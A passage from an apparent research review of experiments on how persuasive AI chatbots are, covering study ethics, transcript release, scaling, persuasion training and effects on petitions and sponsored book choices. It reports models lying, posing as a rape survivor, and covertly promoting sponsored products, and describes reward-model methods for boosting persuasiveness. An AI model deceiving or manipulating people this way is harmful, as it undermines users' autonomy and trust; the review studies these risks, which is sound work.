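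Software can also check messages as the model writes them. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a second model judged whether each mention of basic income fitted naturally into the conversation. If a mention in the last paragraph of a reply seemed forced, the software removed that paragraph before the participant saw it. This was meant to keep the persuasion subtle, but the same method could block threats, invented identities or dangerous medical advice. The platform also raised live alerts about unsafe exchanges. However, a filter catches only what its designers thought of. Human review has limits too, since the Zurich researchers read every comment and still let through one in which the model posed as a rape survivor.

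None of these experiments appears to have had a fixed rule for ending a conversation that was changing someone's beliefs too much. Researchers who collect a rating after every message could set one, such as ending the conversation when belief in a false claim has risen by 40 points. This would cut short the most persuasive conversations and make the model seem less persuasive than it is, so they would have to report how often they ended conversations early.

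Letting people withdraw their data can bias the results, just as dropout does, if those who feel most manipulated are the most likely to withdraw. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* gave participants this choice after revealing the chatbot's strategies, as Hurst's rules require.

### Transcripts that could train a persuader

A transcript with belief ratings from before and after the conversation records what worked on a particular person. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues collected one set of conversations specifically to train models to be more persuasive. Anyone else with enough of these transcripts could use them to train models for the same purpose.

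For this reason, and because the conversations contain personal data, Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of the transcripts from their 2026 experiments under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute. They released 24 examples, along with measures calculated from the rest. By contrast, the designers of PersuasionTrace released all their data and code, and Costello and colleagues publicly posted the conversations from their first conspiracy experiment online, including those in which the AI lied.

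When transcripts are withheld, other researchers can still repeat an experiment by giving a similar model the same instructions, recruiting new people and comparing the average effects. But they can't check whether the original persuader answered people's objections or merely recited facts, because that requires reading both sides of the conversation. Summary measures, such as the number of claims, cover only what the original team chose to measure. Other researchers also can't use the conversations for a yoked replay.

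Mistakes in a study are harder to find without its data. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the criteria in the 2024 DebunkBot paper didn't match those in its published analysis. The researchers gave the journal their raw data and a new analysis, which produced much the same results. Readers can trust a correction like this more when someone outside the team can repeat the calculation.

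Withholding transcripts probably delays a determined company or government only slightly, since either can pay people to talk to its own chatbot. It hinders small groups more, including both scammers and university researchers. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a partial release. Its authors plan to publish the survey data and the claims used in their experiment, but will share the labelled collection of misinformation and the prompts only with researchers whose credentials and purpose they have checked.

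For large collections of persuasive conversations, giving access only to vetted researchers is better than giving it to everyone or to no one, as long as someone other than the original authors decides who gets it, because authors have an interest in refusing their critics. An independent archive could also run other researchers' code on the transcripts without letting them download the text, which would protect participants' privacy.

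### The lack of specific guidelines

No research body appears to have published guidelines specifically for experiments on AI persuasion in 2025 or 2026. The closest document is a response to the Zurich experiment, *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, in which Sarah Gilbert, Michael Zimmer and Nathan Matias call that experiment unethical but defend research of this kind. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which published the response, refers researchers to general guides, such as the ethical guidelines of the Association of Internet Researchers, which are older than ChatGPT.

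General guides to research ethics cover consent and respect for online communities. Persuasive chatbots raise further questions, such as how much a model may lie, whether it may claim to be a person, when the software should end a conversation, and how long after a correction researchers should check participants' beliefs. Each team currently settles these questions with its own committee. Google DeepMind's committee is an internal board chaired by independent academics.

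### How the limits bias the evidence

Some of these precautions make AI look less persuasive than it might be if a criminal used it. Consent forms warn participants, and researchers avoid threats, blackmail and appeals to someone's worst fears. Akbulut and colleagues say the subjects they didn't test include mental health, companionship, romance and the exploitation of vulnerable people. Real manipulators are especially likely to target people who are lonely, ill or in debt, and can spend months gaining their trust.

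Other precautions, such as keeping the stakes small, may make AI look more persuasive. In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, participants also couldn't leave the browser window, because a quick search would have revealed that the charities didn't exist. The deception took away a defence they would have in real life. Costello and colleagues chose people who were already unsure, and such people may be easier to persuade than firm believers or sceptics.

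There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out, so researchers can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a few points. Ethical limits also make it almost impossible to measure an important quantity, how long a harmful false belief lasts. Researchers can follow people for months after a conversation about tax policy or a vaccine, but if a model has just persuaded someone of a falsehood, the researchers have to correct it at once, which ends the measurement.

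Real-world sharing of falsehoods is similarly hard to measure. Costello and colleagues didn't want participants to spread conspiracy theories, so they had them write mock social media posts and rate how likely they would be to share them. Arguments against a theory changed what people were willing to post much more than arguments for it did. That may be because people are more careful about what they say in public, but a mock post has no real consequences for them.

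Ethical limits may affect the measured gain from adaptation more than other results. The most dangerous use of a person's replies would be to find out what the person fears or is ashamed of and exploit it. Ethical experiments mostly measure a milder kind of adaptation, in which a chatbot learns what someone doubts and chooses a better argument. A small gain in these experiments wouldn't show that exploiting fear or shame adds little.

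## How persuasion changes with model size, training and conversation length

Developers release new models every few months, so published experiments often describe models that few people still use. Whether the results still hold depends on what has changed since. A model can be more persuasive because it is larger or newer, has been trained to persuade, writes more in each conversation, or has more turns or more conversations with the same person. Several of these usually change together, so it is hard to tell which one matters.

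### Larger and newer models

The usual measure of a model's size is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into its initial training. The 2025 British experiments included 17 models without any special training in persuasion. The largest, xAI's Grok 3, took about 64,000 times as much compute as the smallest, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in compute went with a persuasive effect 1.59 percentage points larger (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). As a formula,

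gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(larger model's compute ÷ smaller model's compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, so doubling the compute adds about half a point and a hundredfold increase adds 3.2 points.

This average combines two groups of models. The researchers trained the first group, a set of openly available models, for conversation in the same way, so the models differed mainly in size. In this group, a tenfold increase in size added 1.83 points (interval 1.42 to 2.25). The second group consisted of models such as GPT-4o, which their developers had already trained for conversation in their own ways. The estimate for this group was only 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85), so size might have had no effect or as large an effect as in the first group.

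Some of the largest models were less persuasive than smaller ones. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 used an estimated five or six times as much compute and had an effect of 10.5, while Grok 3 used about 12 times as much and had an effect of 9.1. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the March version, had an effect of 8.6. In a direct comparison, the newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one. OpenAI's changes to the model's later training ("post-training") therefore increased persuasion by more than the formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

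*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of single messages, found even less benefit from size. It tested 720 messages by 24 models on 25,982 people. The models ranged from roughly 70 million parameters to GPT-4, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). The largest were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Larger models seemed to do better only because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, which leaves little room for improvement once a model does both. The study, published in PNAS in 2025, predicted that further scaling would make fixed messages little more persuasive. It is now mainly of historical interest because its newest models date from 2024 and it didn't test conversation.

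*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* gives more recent estimates from two American experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, in August 2025, chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges, or that the minimum wage should not rise to $15. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

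| Persuader | College fees | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Campaign video | 13.5 | 5.9 |

Each chatbot figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the differences between neighbouring models could be due to chance. The video figure for the minimum wage comes from an earlier study and is adjusted for differences between the participants. A second experiment in November 2025 tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Across the two experiments, the researchers rank the Claude models as the most persuasive and Grok as the least, although GPT-4.1 had the lowest figure for the minimum wage in August.

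All four chatbots were more persuasive than the campaign videos, whereas an earlier study by some of the same researchers found no significant difference between older models and such videos. The researchers conclude that general improvements in AI have made it much more persuasive. This is plausible, but neither new experiment included an older model, so older and newer models can only be compared across separate studies.

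### Training a model to persuade

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making models more persuasive. One was to train a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations they had collected. The other used a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a message will be:

1. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how far the person's belief would change.
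2. At each turn, the persuader wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in the last experiment.
3. The reward model scored all of them, and the person saw only the one with the highest score.

Imitation added 0.26 points, which was not a significant difference. Choosing replies with the reward model added 2.32 points to the 7.3-point effect of two openly available Llama models, but only 0.63 points to the 9.8-point effect of models that companies had already trained for conversation.

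Some invented numbers show how this kind of selection works. Suppose the possible replies at each turn differ in their true effects with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with those effects. The best of 12 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain per turn is

0.4 × 0.5 × 1.63 ≈ 0.33 points

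Over seven turns this comes to 2.3 points, if the effects add up. Writing 20 replies instead of 12 would raise the gain by only about 15%, because the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.63 for the best of 12. If the replies were half as varied, the gain would halve. Commercial models tend to write much the same reply each time, which Hackenburg and colleagues suggest is why their gain is smaller.

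Selection raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and warn that people with few resources could build strong persuaders. But the method costs more than running Llama alone, because a version of GPT-4o has to choose every reply, and training that version required tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants.

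Changing a model's instructions takes almost no effort and can have a similar effect, as the instruction to rely on facts did in the British experiments. But when the American researchers used that instruction in August 2025 instead of simply telling the models to persuade, GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7. The other three models did 0.7 to 1.8 points better with it, but those differences are small enough to be due to chance. The best instruction for one model may therefore work poorly for its successor, and a test that uses only one instruction could rank models wrongly.

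To estimate the maximum effect of combining these methods, Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to select the 500 conversations with the combinations of model, instructions, training and personalisation predicted to be most persuasive. The effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. Among people who initially disagreed, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2.

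*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment, found the opposite pattern for training. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B with most of its tendency to refuse requests removed. They trained it first on web pages about conspiracy theories, which overcame its remaining refusals, and then on persuasive arguments Anthropic released in 2024. Finally, they used preference optimisation on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed people's minds much more than the other. They saved a copy of the model after each stage and had each copy write texts on ten political issues, tailored to each reader.

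The 835 participants each read texts from one source. On the study's attitude scale, those who read neutral texts moved by 0.056, compared with 0.103 for the conspiracy-trained model, 0.178 after training on persuasive arguments and 0.185 after preference optimisation. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments therefore produced a clear gain (0.30 standard deviations), and preference optimisation added almost nothing (0.03), whereas in the British experiments imitation had failed and choosing between replies had worked.

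The starting models may explain part of this difference. The British researchers began with models that could already hold a conversation, while Dalmiere and colleagues began with one that had just been trained to write like a conspiracy website. Training that model on good arguments may mostly have restored its ability to argue. The preference training that followed reused the same arguments, so the model had little new to learn. Dalmiere and colleagues' readers also couldn't reply, whereas the British reward model could take people's replies into account.

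The results are also fragile. GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral ones, which is odd because GPT-4 has often persuaded people in other experiments. The paper's supplementary analysis estimates that, for someone with a typical starting attitude, GPT-4's texts were more persuasive than the neutral ones and preference optimisation made the small model less persuasive. Those estimates are hard to reconcile with the simple averages. The researchers also hadn't registered their plan in advance.

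### The loss of accuracy

Most changes that made models more persuasive in the British experiments also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and counted claims above 50 as accurate. By this measure, 81% of all claims were accurate. The table shows how four changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

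| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to invent facts instead of giving real ones | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The instruction to rely on facts caused one of the largest drops in accuracy. With it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model told to produce as many striking facts as possible may run out of accurate ones and start producing unreliable ones. In the 500 conversations expected to be most persuasive, models made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations.

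False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, and once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, more false claims weren't associated with more persuasion. A developer could therefore probably make a political chatbot more truthful without making it much less persuasive. In the conspiracy experiments described earlier, however, models were far less successful at promoting conspiracy theories when they had to be accurate. There is plenty of true evidence on both sides of most policy debates, but little for most conspiracy theories.

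Larger models were more accurate when the researchers trained them all the same way, but larger commercial models were not always more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for the small Llama model. The much older GPT-3.5 had an error rate about 13 percentage points lower.

### Longer conversations

The best evidence on how the amount of text affects persuasion comes from the 2026 experiment, where limiting an AI's text to human length and speed reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. The effect of the number of turns is harder to study because people in the 2025 British experiments chose when to stop. No large experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to shorter or longer conversations with the same persuader.

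The small studies that measured belief after every message suggest that most of the change comes early, so doubling the number of turns would add much less than the first few turns did. Spreading conversations over weeks doesn't clearly help either, since the effect of covert persuasion showed no sign of growing over eight weeks. Even where extra turns help, adaptation may matter less, because a fixed plan also has time to cover the common objections, as in the six-objection example.

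The December 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues seems to offer stronger evidence that conversation matters. It combined 12 estimates from seven studies and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.09), but the estimates varied much more than chance would explain. Model type, format (single message or conversation) and topic did not explain this variation individually, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In that combined analysis, AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was 0.49 standard deviations lower in single messages than in conversations.

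That is a large difference, but it depends on very little data. The combined analysis estimates six numbers from 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may fit chance patterns. GPT-4 is the only type of model with results for both formats, but all its single messages were about health and came from one study, and all its conversations were political debates from another. Separating format from topic therefore requires assuming that the difference between health and politics was the same for GPT-4 as for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The analysis uses a conversation about health with GPT-4 as its reference point, which none of the seven studies included. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4 once format and topic are held constant, which is hard to believe.

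### Does adaptation improve with scale?

More capable models might be better at learning from a person's replies and choosing what to say next. If so, the gain from adaptation would grow with each generation, and results from 2025 would understate the gain for later models. GPT-4.5 was 3.60 points more persuasive in conversation than with a fixed message, compared with 2.94 points for GPT-4o, which could mean that the larger model made better use of replies.

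The two figures are only 0.66 points apart, and they come from different experiments with different participants and issues. About 1,500 people read GPT-4o's message. If the residual standard deviation was 15 points, as in the earlier sample-size calculations, GPT-4o's figure alone has a margin of error of about 0.8 points. The proportional gains are also similar, as conversation was 48% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. A model that argues slightly better in every format would show this pattern without being any better at adapting. Because the conversations were much longer than the messages, a larger advantage could also mean that GPT-4.5 fitted more facts into the extra space.

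The same problem affects Hackenburg and colleagues' broader suggestion that scale may help more in conversations than in single messages. A 200-word message has room for only a few facts, however many the model knows. A larger model can use more of its knowledge in a long conversation, and it could do so even if it ignored the person's replies.

In simulated conversations, the advantage of stronger models also grows with more rounds. In tests by Cheng and You, DeepSeek-R1 beat Llama 3.1 8B by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale after one round and by 0.85 after three. The weaker model's gain grew more in relative terms, though, rising about tenfold, from 0.04 to 0.42, while DeepSeek-R1's rose about fivefold.

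The lead also widened more against some targets than others. The table shows DeepSeek-R1's lead over an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, against three simulated targets.

| Target | Lead after one round | Lead after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The lead grew no matter which model was the target, so the pattern isn't specific to one model. But three rounds contain more text than one, and a strong model may simply have more good arguments left by the third round. Cheng and You also found that larger models' messages became less alike as the conversation went on, but a fixed script could produce the same result.

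The reward model may be a better clue, because it chose each reply after reading what the person had written. With the Llama models, its choices added 1.15 claims per conversation. At the rate of 0.30 points per claim found in the same experiments, the extra claims would account for

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points

of the 2.32-point gain. Something else must explain most of the rest, and a better fit to the person's replies is one possibility. Clearer or more confident writing is another. Researchers could find out by training a second reward model that sees only the persuader's side of the conversation. If its choices persuaded people just as well, the first one's success would owe little to the replies.

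### Signing petitions and choosing books

Almost all of these estimates concern opinions, and they may not hold for what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 14,779 British adults discussed one of several real petitions with a model and could then sign it with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026. The second experiment used newer models on average, but it also used different instructions and some different petitions, so the increase can't be attributed to the newer models. Within each experiment, results were broadly similar across models.

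The second experiment compared eight strategies. Presenting facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, less than any other strategy. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. A version that could choose freely among all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points. That version may have done well by adapting to each person, or by using several techniques on everyone. With about 1,000 people per strategy, its 2.5-point lead over the runner-up could also be due to chance.

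The correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Both estimates are imprecise. With 15 points, the 95% interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link remains possible. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, so there was little variation for the effects on attitudes to predict.

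Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. This makes it more likely that the difference between opinion and action is real. Someone who agrees with a petition doesn't need more facts about it and may only need a reason to sign it now. A persuader could use that person's replies to find out what is stopping them from signing, rather than what they doubt.

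In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American readers pick an e-book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles, a fifth of which were randomly marked as sponsored.

| How people chose | Share who picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
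| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

Using a chatbot instead of a search engine made a significant difference only when the researchers told the chatbot to promote particular books. The five models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did not differ significantly from each other. But only about 80 people used each model in each version, so a difference of 15 points could have gone undetected.

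The amount of text mattered here too, but mainly relative to how much the chatbot wrote about the alternatives. The openly promotional chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an ordinary one. Sponsored books sold better in conversations where the chatbot added warnings to its descriptions of the other books or said little about them. The chatbot rarely made things up. These sales patterns don't prove that the tactics worked, since the chatbot chose them in response to each reader.

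The promotional chatbot also linked sponsored books often to what readers had told it about their tastes, and those conversations were more likely to end with a sponsored choice. Salvi and colleagues didn't show anyone equally promotional descriptions written in advance, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using readers' answers from that of a good sales pitch.
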